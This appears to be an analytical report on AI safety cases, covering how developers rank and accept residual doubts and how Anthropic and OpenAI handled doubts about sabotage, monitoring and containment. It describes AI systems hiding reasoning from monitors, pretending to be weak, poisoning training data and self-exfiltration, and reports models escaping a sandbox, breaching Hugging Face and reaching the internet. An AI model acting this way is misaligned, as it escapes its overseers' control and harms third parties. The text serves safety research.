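The scoring formula does not account for harm. Two defeaters that would reduce confidence equally get the same impact score, even if one could lead to the loss of a day's business and the other to many deaths.

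In their review of Google DeepMind's case, Barrett and colleagues assess how critical the whole system is by severity, exposure and controllability, as is done in car safety. Severity is how bad the harm would be, exposure is how often or how widely the dangerous situation could arise, and controllability is whether anyone could prevent the harm in time. The same criteria are also useful for individual defeaters. D1 and D2 both concern controllability, because stopping an attack requires the developer to notice it and someone to turn the model off.

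Suppose the model is already in use and the harm from an attack grows steadily with each day the model stays online. If D1 is true and detection takes three weeks, the model stays online for 27 days instead of 7, or 20 extra days. Multiplying the extra days by the probability and dividing by the effort gives

0.75 × 20 / 0.6 = 25.

If D2 would keep the model online for d extra days, the corresponding figure is 0.65 × d / 0.8. This is greater than 25 when d is more than about 31, so the team should start with D2 if it thinks reluctant managers could delay a shutdown by more than a month.

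Severity needs to be combined with probability and effort. If severity alone decided the order, anyone could move a doubt to the top of the list by describing a terrible enough outcome. Before release, severity matters mainly because it affects which defeaters are fatal. After release, the developer can also reduce the harm while it investigates, for example by restricting access to the model.

### Asking language models for probabilities

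All these rules need a probability for each defeater. One established way to estimate it is the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and revise their own. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) says that a three-round study with human experts typically takes three to four months, which is too slow for most decisions about releasing a model.

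Barrett and colleagues had neither the time nor the experts for such a study, so they simulated one. They set up 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 expert roles such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The copies made up to five rounds of estimates and stopped early if their answers were close enough. Copies that changed their answers less between rounds counted for more in the final average.

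The panel estimated whether eight defeaters from the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues were true. The table gives the average of ten runs.

| Defeater | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut models down | 67% |
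| Evaluators may bias the tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Developers can't see how others enhance their models | 62% |
| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% |

Barrett and colleagues first tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions all appeared after the model's training data ended and had known answers by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, even though the human forecasts could draw on more recent news. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

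This supports the table less than it seems to. A ranking requires telling likely events from unlikely ones, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to do that. If 35 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not help rank the events.

The defeaters also lack the definite answers that the Metaculus questions have. Serious attacks obviously "may" stay undisclosed, so 69% can't be the probability that the sentence is true as written. The panel must have been answering some other question, such as whether many attacks stay undisclosed, and the copies may not all have chosen the same one. Repeated runs gave similar results, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points, but this shows only that the model answers consistently.

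Even if we accept the estimates, they don't help much in deciding which defeaters to investigate first. Suppose the eight defeaters are independent, take equal effort to investigate, and would each defeat the argument if true. A team that starts with the most likely will investigate 1.38 defeaters on average before it finds a true one. A team that investigates the seven most likely in reverse order will average 1.57. The estimates are stronger evidence that the template needs more work than they are for any particular order. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to mitigate or eliminate most of these defeaters.

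### Later models as forecasters

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and three open models to simulate panels of five experts. They hid the success rates of particular AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks and asked the panels to estimate them. The GPT-5.1 and Claude panels were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the tasks. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

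But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. After discussion, estimates from one model in different roles differed by 0.5 points, while estimates from different models in the same role differed by 4.4. Many copies of one model in different roles may therefore provide little more than one opinion. Lorenz and Fritz also traced one large disagreement with human experts to an ambiguous question, and the gap mostly closed when they reworded it. A team that uses this method should therefore rewrite its defeaters as precise claims first.

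*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares simulated and human experts on a model of ransomware attacks. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But the simulated experts' risk estimates didn't always rise as the AI system became able to do harder tasks, whereas the human estimates did. Such inconsistencies could easily put two defeaters in the wrong order.

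AI systems have become much better at forecasting future events. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites results from 2024 in which the best language model without access to human forecasts scored 0.136, compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had claimed that an AI system's performance was indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on the same benchmark.

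The best human forecasts are still hard for AI models to beat. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Guo (2026) had four frontier models forecast all 104 matches, and none beat the betting market's Brier score. All four models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so a developer who consults several models should not count them as independent experts.

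None of these experiments tests whether a model can judge if a defeater is true. The result of a football match is known the same evening, but nobody may ever learn whether managers would have ignored a shutdown protocol. Current models are probably good enough for a first estimate, especially if a team has no time to consult experts, but people who know the system should check that estimate.

### How precise the probabilities need to be

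A rough estimate is often enough, because only the order matters. If D2 has a probability of 0.65 and both defeaters would be fatal, D1 stays first under the ratio rule unless its probability is below about 0.49. A team that is sure D1 is more likely true than not can therefore start work without an exact figure.

*Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) covers the case where a tester knows only a range for each probability and wants the lowest expected cost in the worst case. When one fatal flaw ends the search, the worst case is that every probability is at the bottom of its range, because the search then lasts longest. So the team can apply the ratio rule to the lowest figures. If D1 is between 0.5 and 0.9 and D2 is between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratios are 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83 and 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so D1 still comes first.

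Biased estimates are a bigger danger than imprecise ones. Managers who would rather not discuss D2 can give it a low probability and a high effort estimate, and it will stay at the bottom of the list until the release date. One safeguard comes from the external review of Google DeepMind's case, in which Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers decide which parts of a case are weakest before they see the developer's own assessment. If the reviewers rank D2 first and the developer ranked it last, somebody should ask why before the team begins work.

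## When a doubt may be carried as residual

Even a team that works through its defeaters in a sensible order will usually have some left when the release decision is due. More work would resolve some of these, but others would remain whatever the team did. For example, engineers can have good evidence that a system designed to survive two faults is adequate for any expected mission, but a third fault could always occur. If the developer knowingly accepts such a doubt, with reasons, it becomes a residual doubt.

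Bloomfield and Rushby ignore residual doubts when they judge whether a case is sound. They admit that this looks odd, because they become confident that a system has no serious faults while ignoring doubts that might reveal one. They defend the practice by saying that the developer has separately shown the risk from these doubts to be insignificant. The practice therefore depends on how well the developer can show this.

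### Three kinds of residual doubt and a proposed fourth

In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby sorted residual doubts by the part of the argument they affect:

- Deductiveness doubts concern gaps between the subclaims and the parent claim. An argument that covers one fault and two faults has a gap, because it leaves out three.
- Evidential doubts concern weaknesses in the evidence. Assessors should already have allowed for the weaknesses of each test, so this category is mainly for small problems that affect a whole type of evidence. In static analysis, for example, a program checks another program without running it. People have to review the cases it can't decide, and they sometimes make mistakes.
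- Interior doubts concern the reasoning steps between the evidence and the top-level claim.

A developer may carry a doubt about an interior step of the argument as residual if the step seems right but its written justification is unconvincing. If someone suspects that the step itself is wrong, Bloomfield and Rushby want the developer to investigate and eliminate the doubt, because correcting one step may mean changing others nearby. In the seven-day plan for taking a model offline, for example, someone might suspect that reports of attacks wait over the weekend before anyone acts on them. That would be a doubt about the step itself, because it challenges the assumption that the stages follow one another without delay.

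This ban doesn't cover every serious doubt. D2, the worry that managers under pressure won't follow the shutdown protocol, challenges the step from a successful drill to the claim that shutdown takes a day. That step starts from evidence, so it doesn't count as interior. D2 is therefore an evidential doubt, and the ban doesn't apply to it. But if managers didn't follow the protocol, a dangerous model could stay online for much longer than a weekend, so a doubt's category is a poor guide to how much it matters.

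Bloomfield and Rushby also use the three categories to limit the probability that the top-level claim C is false:

P(C is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts).

If a claim C is false, then some of the evidence is false, a reasoning step is false, or the argument has a gap. If the probabilities of these three faults are 1%, 2% and 0.5%, the chance that C is false is at most their sum, 3.5%. This limit holds only if the developer has identified every doubt, because the sum leaves out any doubt nobody has thought of.

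In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues tentatively propose a fourth category, contextual doubt, for outside conditions that affect safety but that the developer can't control. For instance, a developer might assume that attackers won't soon get much better tools of their own. This category overlaps with the existing ones. The third fault also comes from outside, and Bloomfield and Rushby count it as a deductiveness doubt, because an argument that assumes certain conditions has a gap unless it also deals with other conditions. Adding a fourth term to the sum would therefore count some doubts twice. The label is still useful for identifying doubts that more work on the model won't remove and that someone will have to watch after release.

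### The test for acceptance

A developer who wants to carry a doubt as residual must estimate how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and show that the resulting risk is below a threshold for concern. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby worded the test more strictly. The developer must consider the chance that treating the doubt as residual was wrong, together with the worst consequences that could follow. They use four grades.

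| Grade | Meaning | May it remain at the final assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt alone exceeds the threshold | No, the developer must eliminate or reduce it |
| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if it is also manageable |
| Manageable | A class of minor doubts stays below the threshold in number and combined severity | Yes |
| Negligible | Many similar doubts together stay below the threshold | Yes |

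So a developer can't accept a doubt merely because nobody can resolve it. For example, RobotCorp doesn't know how the coding agent might change its employees' behaviour, and Barrett and colleagues rate this doubt as high in severity. If "high" means above the threshold, RobotCorp can't carry the doubt as residual. It would have to reduce the risk, for instance by letting fewer employees use the agent, or do without the agent.

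Grading a doubt takes less precision than a full calculation of risk, since the developer only has to show that the risk is well below the threshold, but it leaves a lot to judgement. In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby gave the human review of undecided cases in static analysis as an example of a negligible doubt. In 2024, they used the same example for a minor doubt and added that "10 might be OK, but not 100". The later grade seems better, because reviewers' mistakes can accumulate. But if the scale's inventors can move their own example between grades, a company that wants to release a product could easily move a doubt to a lower grade.

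### D1 as a residual doubt

Barrett and colleagues try the test on D1, narrowed to a doubt about whether the monitoring is fast enough. Following Bloomfield and Rushby, they set this doubt aside when they weigh the evidence for the monitoring, and assess the doubt's risk separately.

The claim is that monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day. Evidence that it detects them eventually supports only a much weaker claim, so there is a problem even before the risk assessment begins. The developer has set aside the one-day limit, but the rest of the plan depends on it and has no slack to absorb a delay. It would be more honest to claim a longer detection time and then argue that the extra harm is tolerable.

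Suppose the developer goes ahead anyway. It needs to estimate

attacks per year × chance of late detection × extra harm from late detection.

Let the threshold be an expected loss of $50 million a year. One analyst expects an attack every two years, a 20% chance of late detection and $300 million of extra harm:

0.5 × 0.2 × $300 million = $30 million.

On these figures D1 is minor. Another analyst expects two attacks a year, a 50% chance of late detection and $1 billion of extra harm:

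2 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $1 billion.

D1 is now significant, at 20 times the threshold. The figures are invented, but it is hard to see what evidence would settle the disagreement, because a new type of attack has no track record. The 2024 wording makes the developer's position harder to defend, since nobody can say what the worst consequences of an unknown attack would be.

Barrett and colleagues recognise this as a general difficulty for frontier AI. The cyber template relies on monitoring because nobody can assess unknown attacks in advance, but accepting a doubt about the monitoring as residual requires assessing those attacks. The same doubt would apply to a second monitoring system that checked the first.

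The developer could pay testers to invent new attacks, keep the details from the monitoring team and time how long detection takes. That would give some evidence about the chance of late detection, although only for attacks that the testers could think of. It would give much less evidence about how often real attackers will succeed or how much damage they will do.

If the developer still can't estimate the risk, D1 should keep the default setting in Bloomfield and Rushby's software, Clarissa/ASCE, which is for doubts whose severity nobody has determined yet. The developer bears the burden of proof, so if it can't show that the risk is below the threshold, it can't accept the doubt, and the top-level claim stays unsupported.

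### Whether resilience solves the problem

Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers could place more emphasis on resilience, and argue that it will be sufficient even when they can't foresee the harm. They don't develop the argument, but it might go like this:

1. Whatever method an attack uses, its victims can recover before the harm exceeds some amount H.
2. There will be at most r such attacks a year.
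3. The product r × H is below the threshold for concern.
4. So the risk is tolerable, even though we don't know what the attacks will be.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on how an attack works. A hospital can rehearse losing all its computers without specifying the cause. In the RobotCorp study, Barrett and colleagues make a related point about uncertainty in general. When people can foresee only the next step, they should be able to recover if that step is a mistake, and when they can foresee even less, they may have to concentrate on preparing for different outcomes.

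Premise 1 is the weak point because it is still a claim about every possible attack, including those nobody has imagined. Suppose an attacker quietly corrupts a company's backups for six weeks before acting visibly. The company would have recovered easily from a sudden attack, but now it has no usable backups to restore. Its resilience depended on noticing the attack in time, which is the ability that D1 calls into question.

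Another difficulty is that a developer may not control the systems its model could be used to harm. RobotCorp can build physical safety controls into its own robots, but a company that sells access to a general-purpose model can't rebuild the backup systems of everyone its customers might attack. It can only limit the possible damage in other ways, such as by releasing the model to a few vetted customers first. Some harms also can't be undone. A hospital can restore its patients' records after an attack, but the thief will still know what was in them.

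Premise 2 also needs a rate, and the developer doesn't know the rate for novel attacks. If H is small enough, a very rough upper limit on the rate will do. The resilience argument is therefore most convincing where the harm is reversible and the developer controls the systems that would have to recover. A company that uses a coding agent internally, and can restore all its code from protected copies, may be able to carry a doubt about slow detection on these grounds. The argument is much weaker for a model on general release.

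### How small doubts add up

A developer who tests each doubt separately against the threshold can accept too many of them. Suppose the threshold is again $50 million a year and each minor doubt carries an expected loss of $4 million. Ten such doubts total $40 million, which is tolerable, but a hundred total $400 million, eight times the threshold.

Bloomfield and Rushby use static analysis to show how doubts that are each minor could together pose an unacceptable risk. In the worst case, every case the tool left undecided is a real bug that the human reviewers missed. Each bug might appear very rarely, but users might still encounter one or another unacceptably often. The developer would then need a better checking tool or an additional kind of analysis. Self-driving cars can have a similar problem when there are many rare reasons for misreading a scene. But the consequences if doubts prove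 true matter more than the number of doubts. Even frequent misreadings may have little effect, because a car that misreads one video frame usually reads the next one correctly.

In frontier AI, different teams may write the cases for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Each team might accept eight minor doubts and consider this reasonable, while nobody notices that the company has accepted 24. If each doubt has a 1% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that at least one is true is

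1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%.

Somebody therefore has to keep a single list of residual doubts for the whole company and decide in advance how much total residual risk the company may carry.

Adding up the doubts isn't enough if they have a common cause. Suppose each of the three stages of the seven-day plan has a 10% chance of overrunning by ten days. The table compares two extremes, one where the stages overrun independently and one where a single cause, such as a cut to the safety budget, makes all three overrun together.

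| | Independent causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one stage overruns | 27% | 10% |
| Chance that all three overrun | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average delay | 3 days | 3 days |

The shared cause makes the plan less likely to fail and leaves the average delay unchanged, but it makes a 30-day delay 100 times as likely. If the harm from an attack grows faster than the delay, because the attack spreads, the shared cause is much more dangerous. A developer who looks at each stage separately will see the same 10% in both cases.

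A shared cause does even more damage when a developer relies on several safeguards and needs only one to work. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail 0.1% of the time. If that 10% includes a 2% chance of a single event that disables all three, the chance that they all fail is slightly above 2%, about 20 times higher. In RobotCorp's register, Barrett and colleagues give a high severity to the doubt that its safeguards might share a weakness, and these figures suggest they are right. Developers should grade doubts with a likely common cause as a group.

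### Who accepts the doubt and what they sign

Bloomfield and Rushby want an assessment to end with a sentencing statement, in which the evaluators explain their understanding of the system, their judgement of the case and their decision on deployment. They object to assessors signing off a case after sampling parts of it. An evaluator can conclude that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient for a judgement. Under the suggested headings, the evaluator must declare, among other things, that they understand the system and what is at stake, have actively explored doubts, have considered biases and fallacies, and have identified what evidence could prove them wrong.

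The statement would be more useful if the evaluator had to list the doubts, since anyone can sign a declaration that they explored them. Bloomfield and Rushby say elsewhere that the statement should cover residual doubts, but the suggested headings don't include one for them. For D1, the entry could give the grade, the estimated risk, the reasons for tolerating it and the name of the person who accepted it.

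The executives who make the final decision may have little technical background. Barrett and colleagues propose giving them a one-page visual summary that rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. Agreement counts as high only if it comes from people with different incentives. Barrett and colleagues also recommend stating risks negatively, because people take more risks when they hear the positive version. Patients, for instance, accept a drug more readily when they hear that 90% of people have no side effects than when they hear that 10% do.

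This is sensible advice, but an accepted doubt could easily disappear from such a summary. Under Assurance 2.0, a residual doubt counts as false, so accepting D1 would not lower the argument's rating. The executive needs a separate line, in the negative form: "We may take more than a day to notice one new attack in five." Barrett and colleagues suggest testing summaries on their intended readers, without involving the people who designed the summaries. A good test would be to ask executives which doubts they had just accepted.

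The RobotCorp study adds what Barrett and colleagues call a Personal Understanding Statement, which the decision-maker writes personally. It includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. For each item, they record how well they understand it and whether the decision depends on understanding it. The table shows two invented entries for the seven-day plan.

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | Response |
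|---|---|---|---|
| How the monitoring software ranks its alerts | Its role only | No, only on how soon alerts arrive | Record the gap and carry on |
| Why the company expects to detect new attacks within a day | Partial | Yes | Learn more, rely on someone else's judgement and justify doing so, or refuse to decide |

The decision-maker's understanding can then be sufficient, sufficient subject to reservations, or insufficient. Unlike a list of residual doubts, this register records gaps in one person's knowledge. The definition of a residual doubt requires the executive to accept it knowingly, so an executive who doesn't understand D1 can't accept it as residual, though one who understands it perfectly may still be wrong to accept it.

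Barrett and colleagues devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, such as defending the case without AI help, but nobody has taken them yet. Their proposal also leaves open how far a decision-maker may rely on others. A chief executive might defer to the head of technology, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Everyone in the chain could then sign in good faith even if nobody senior had thought about D1.

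### When to reopen an accepted doubt

Accepting a doubt as residual is a judgement about a particular system at a particular time. RobotCorp's top-level claim covers three months and a stated combination of model version, supporting software and permissions. Barrett and colleagues propose that if RobotCorp moved from Gemini 2.5 to a later version, the agent would lose its right to add code to the product until the company had validated the new combination.

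A trigger, such as a new model version or a cut in the monitoring budget, reopens a doubt when something relevant changes, but only if somebody notices the change. If the developer promises to reconsider D1 when an attack goes undetected for more than a day, and the monitoring is as poor as D1 suggests, the developer may learn of the attack months later. An expiry date doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, so it is especially useful for doubts about monitoring. However, people can renew an acceptance out of habit, so renewal should require fresh evidence.

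Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification.

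Providers that sign must therefore say when their justification would cease to hold. Signing is voluntary, although companies that don't sign still have to comply with the EU's AI Act by other means. Signatories also don't have to list what would reopen each individual doubt. A company could name a general condition, such as a large increase in the model's capabilities, without mentioning that its monitoring might be too slow.

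### Relabelling a doubt to get a release approved

Suppose a release is due on Friday and nobody can refute D1, the last open defeater. Marking D1 as residual would let the release go ahead without any change to the model or the monitoring. Critics can reasonably object that this lets a company record any doubt that blocks a release as residual and proceed anyway.

The objection is more pressing because the definition of a residual doubt has loosened. In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby described residual doubts as those that developers are "unable to eliminate or mitigate". By 2024, they also included doubts that developers "have chosen not to eliminate". The later wording is realistic, since it would be foolish to spend a year removing a trivial doubt, but under it a developer no longer has to show that it tried to remove a doubt before calling it residual.

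The rules forbid carrying a significant doubt, but the developer usually grades the doubts. In the example above, honest analysts could place the risk from D1 anywhere from $30 million to $1 billion a year, and a company under pressure will find the lower figure more persuasive. The rule helps only if someone sets the threshold before the doubts are known, and if any doubt that nobody can grade stays open.

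Another reply is that whoever accepts a doubt has to record the reasons, and may have to defend them after an accident. That should deter the most blatant relabelling, provided that people outside the company can see the record. It will do less to stop a manager who sincerely believes a convenient estimate. In that situation, reviewers can use a question from the RobotCorp study and ask whether the case acknowledges its doubts locally but neutralises them globally, for example by discussing D1 candidly on page 90 but claiming safety without qualification on page 1.

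The best reply is that banning residual doubts would be worse. No developer can eliminate every doubt, so under a ban developers could finish a case only by leaving out the doubts they couldn't answer. Engineers would soon learn not to write those doubts down.

This reply justifies carrying residual doubts, but not letting the developer approve its own. Barrett and colleagues suggest an independent authority for shutdown decisions, and that authority could approve residual doubts too. Managers who are reluctant to shut a model down because they would lose revenue have the same reason to accept D1 just before a release.

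## How stated doubts have entered decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough since 2025 for outsiders to see part of how they handle doubts. Neither appears to have published a register of defeaters, and some of their practices only resemble the methods of Assurance 2.0. A doubt has entered a decision only if somebody stated it, the company answered it, and the answer came in time to change what the company did.

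### Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a safety argument about two models it had already released, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of the models taking misaligned actions on their own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks.

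Google DeepMind published its scheming safety case five months before Anthropic's report. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, an outside commentary, is therefore not quite right to call Anthropic's report the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. But Anthropic's argument also covered what its models tend to do, while Google DeepMind's covered only what its model could do.

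Anthropic lists nine pathways by which a model could prepare the ground for a catastrophe. They include hiding weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models, copying itself out of the company and distorting decisions in a major government. For each pathway, Anthropic names the factors that reduce the risk and estimates their strength. It also makes three claims that count against all nine, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises roughly as follows:

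1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

The argument based on nine pathways needs a side-claim that low risk on each pathway means low risk overall. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety arguments, assessed this side-claim separately and agreed with it.

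The three claims give the argument some redundancy. Roughly speaking, a model would have to be capable enough, secretive enough and consistently motivated, so all three claims would have to be false. Suppose the chances that they are false are 5%, 20% and 20%, and that they are independent. The chance that all three are false is then

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2%.

These numbers are invented, but they are useful for seeing what METR's objections do to the argument.

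Anthropic raised several doubts about its case and answered them. One was that Opus 4 might be pretending to be weak. Anthropic replied that this would be a poor strategy, because an unreliable model gets less use and fewer permissions, and so fewer chances to commit sabotage. Another was that the model might have learnt during training to cheat at its tasks and keep quiet about it. Anthropic replied that mentions of cheating in the model's written reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code. Each doubt is a defeater with a subcase, although Anthropic did not draw them in a diagram.

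### What METR disputed and what Anthropic changed

Two Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review of the report, and METR wrote an external one. This resembles the procedure of Barrett and colleagues, in which challengers inside the company go first and outside challengers follow, except that these two reviews overlapped. METR began its review on 20 August and saw the last draft on 26 October, two days before publication.

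METR grades the issues it raises by their effect on the conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change it, a significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably change it. The final review has nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. An earlier version had 17 minor issues and six significant ones. At least 11 of those 23 were gone from the final review, and probably more, because some of the final 12 were new. METR says the published report addresses many of the issues it had raised.

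The table shows the three significant issues that remained.

| METR's objection | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| The model could hide misaligned goals without ever reasoning about them in writing | Claim 2, and the reliability of monitoring |
| The model might recognise a test without writing anything that shows it | Claim 3, which relies heavily on tests of the model's alignment |
| Anthropic doesn't explain how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data | The assessments of those two pathways |

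The objections in the first two rows both rest on the possibility that the model can conceal things by habit, without planning the concealment in words. If it can, Claims 2 and 3 could easily fail together. In the invented example, the chance that all three claims are false would then rise from 0.2% to 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of the limited capabilities of Opus 4 and experience with earlier models. Its conclusion therefore depends largely on Claim 1, which gets weaker as models improve. If Claim 1 were false, the 1% would become 20%. METR recommended that Anthropic develop ways to establish an upper bound on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

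Several of METR's minor objections were to Anthropic's answers rather than its original claims. For example, METR did not accept that pretending to be weak would be a poor strategy for a misaligned model, which might want to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. METR also doubted the value of an exercise in which auditors found a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The flaw was broad, common and surprising, so finding it is little evidence that auditors would catch a subtle one.

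METR's more general complaint was that Anthropic should say which evidence is critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong. An argument in the form Assurance 2.0 requires would show this, because each item of evidence supports a particular claim. Without that structure, reviewers have to work out for themselves how much each objection weakens the conclusion.

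One of METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its own evidence. METR had sent the company a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing about deception or cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such penalties may teach a model to leave plans to deceive or cheat out of this text, and anyone monitoring it will then miss them. Anthropic first replied that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

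This is the clearest documented use of a defeater at either company. An outsider questioned a specific assumption, the developer investigated and found some substance to the doubt, and the argument changed. But it could not have affected the release of Opus 4 or 4.1, because both models were already in use. For the same reason, Anthropic did not accept any of METR's three significant doubts at release. It published the report alongside METR's review, with the doubts unresolved, so that readers could see them.

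Under Assurance 2.0, those open doubts would leave the top-level claim unsupported. METR's grades are more lenient because a significant doubt can remain if the reviewer thinks the conclusion still holds. That is a sensible way to advise a decision-maker, but it doesn't meet Assurance 2.0's stricter test for accepting a residual doubt.

### Anthropic's 2026 reports

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version and describes the evidence as generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. METR then reviewed a revised version received on 3 March and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them. METR (2026) said it expected the public report to resemble the March version in content and would publish another review if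 any changes materially affected its opinions.

The second review is a useful addition to the 2025 procedure because it lets readers compare the objections before and after a revision, much as they could with a register that keeps defeaters after they have been addressed. In 2025, readers learnt how many issues had disappeared between drafts but saw only the final review.

METR (2026) did the same for a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and development. The concern there is that models could take over the work of building better AI systems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and still has at least two objections:

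- Anthropic relies on survey responses, but METR's earlier research found that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.
- Anthropic's argument misses the possibility that models could speed up AI research substantially before they fully automate it.

Better evidence could answer the objection about surveys. The objection about speed is harder to answer because it challenges the reasoning. Suppose researchers with AI help make three years of progress in one year, while people still do a tenth of the work. The claim that the model can't fully automate research would be true, but the danger it was meant to rule out might already exist.

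The public record doesn't show that METR's doubts affected any release in 2026. METR published its review of the sabotage report on 12 March and its review of the research section on 8 May, both after the release of Opus 4.6. The research section covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so METR notes that it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic therefore already had a model that needed its own safety case while reviewers were still discussing the case for Opus 4.6.

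### Doubts that OpenAI discovered in operation

Reviewers at Anthropic found the doubts by reading and asking questions, whereas OpenAI learnt of several in 2026 through failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from July, in which a model trained to work for long periods failed during limited use by employees, in ways that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The failures amount to an undercutting defeater, because they show that a model could pass the old tests and still misbehave.

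The Hugging Face breach in July was much more serious. OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objects to descriptions of the models as "rogue". She believes that they were pursuing the task OpenAI had given them and that few people understand the limits of sandboxing.

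Khlaaf may well be right about the cause, but a safety argument based on containment fails either way. It depends on the claim that the model cannot get out, whatever it is trying to do, and the breach was a counter-example. OpenAI later wrote that the breach showed "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models.

In response, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company also tightened permissions and network access across its research systems. By November, it was training frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and having its strongest models try to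 break out. It also monitored all internal uses of frontier models that involved tools.

In September a model in training used a mistake in the new arrangements' network settings to reach the internet and query a public chatbot. The claim that models in training had no internet access was therefore false. But monitoring caught the problem, and OpenAI could investigate while the run was still under way, so the failure of one safeguard left the wider safety claim unsupported but did not make it false.

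OpenAI responded to these incidents much as a developer would respond to a defeater. It identified a claim that had failed, stopped some of its work and changed the system. But OpenAI doesn't describe the incidents as defeaters, and there is no public sign that anyone had entered the doubts in a safety case beforehand. A negative case is supposed to prompt these steps before harm occurs, whereas OpenAI stopped trusting its sandbox only after Hugging Face had to contain an intrusion.

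Outsiders also depend on the developer to disclose such incidents. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of them only after others had made them public. According to Reuters, the company knew that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring of 2026 but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

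On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour, with six reports. The earliest case dated from October 2025 and could have helped an outside reviewer looking for defeaters in the summer of 2026. OpenAI warns that the reports describe individual cases and don't show how often misalignment occurs, so a reviewer can use them as counter-examples but not to estimate a probability.

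### OpenAI's detection times and the seven-day plan

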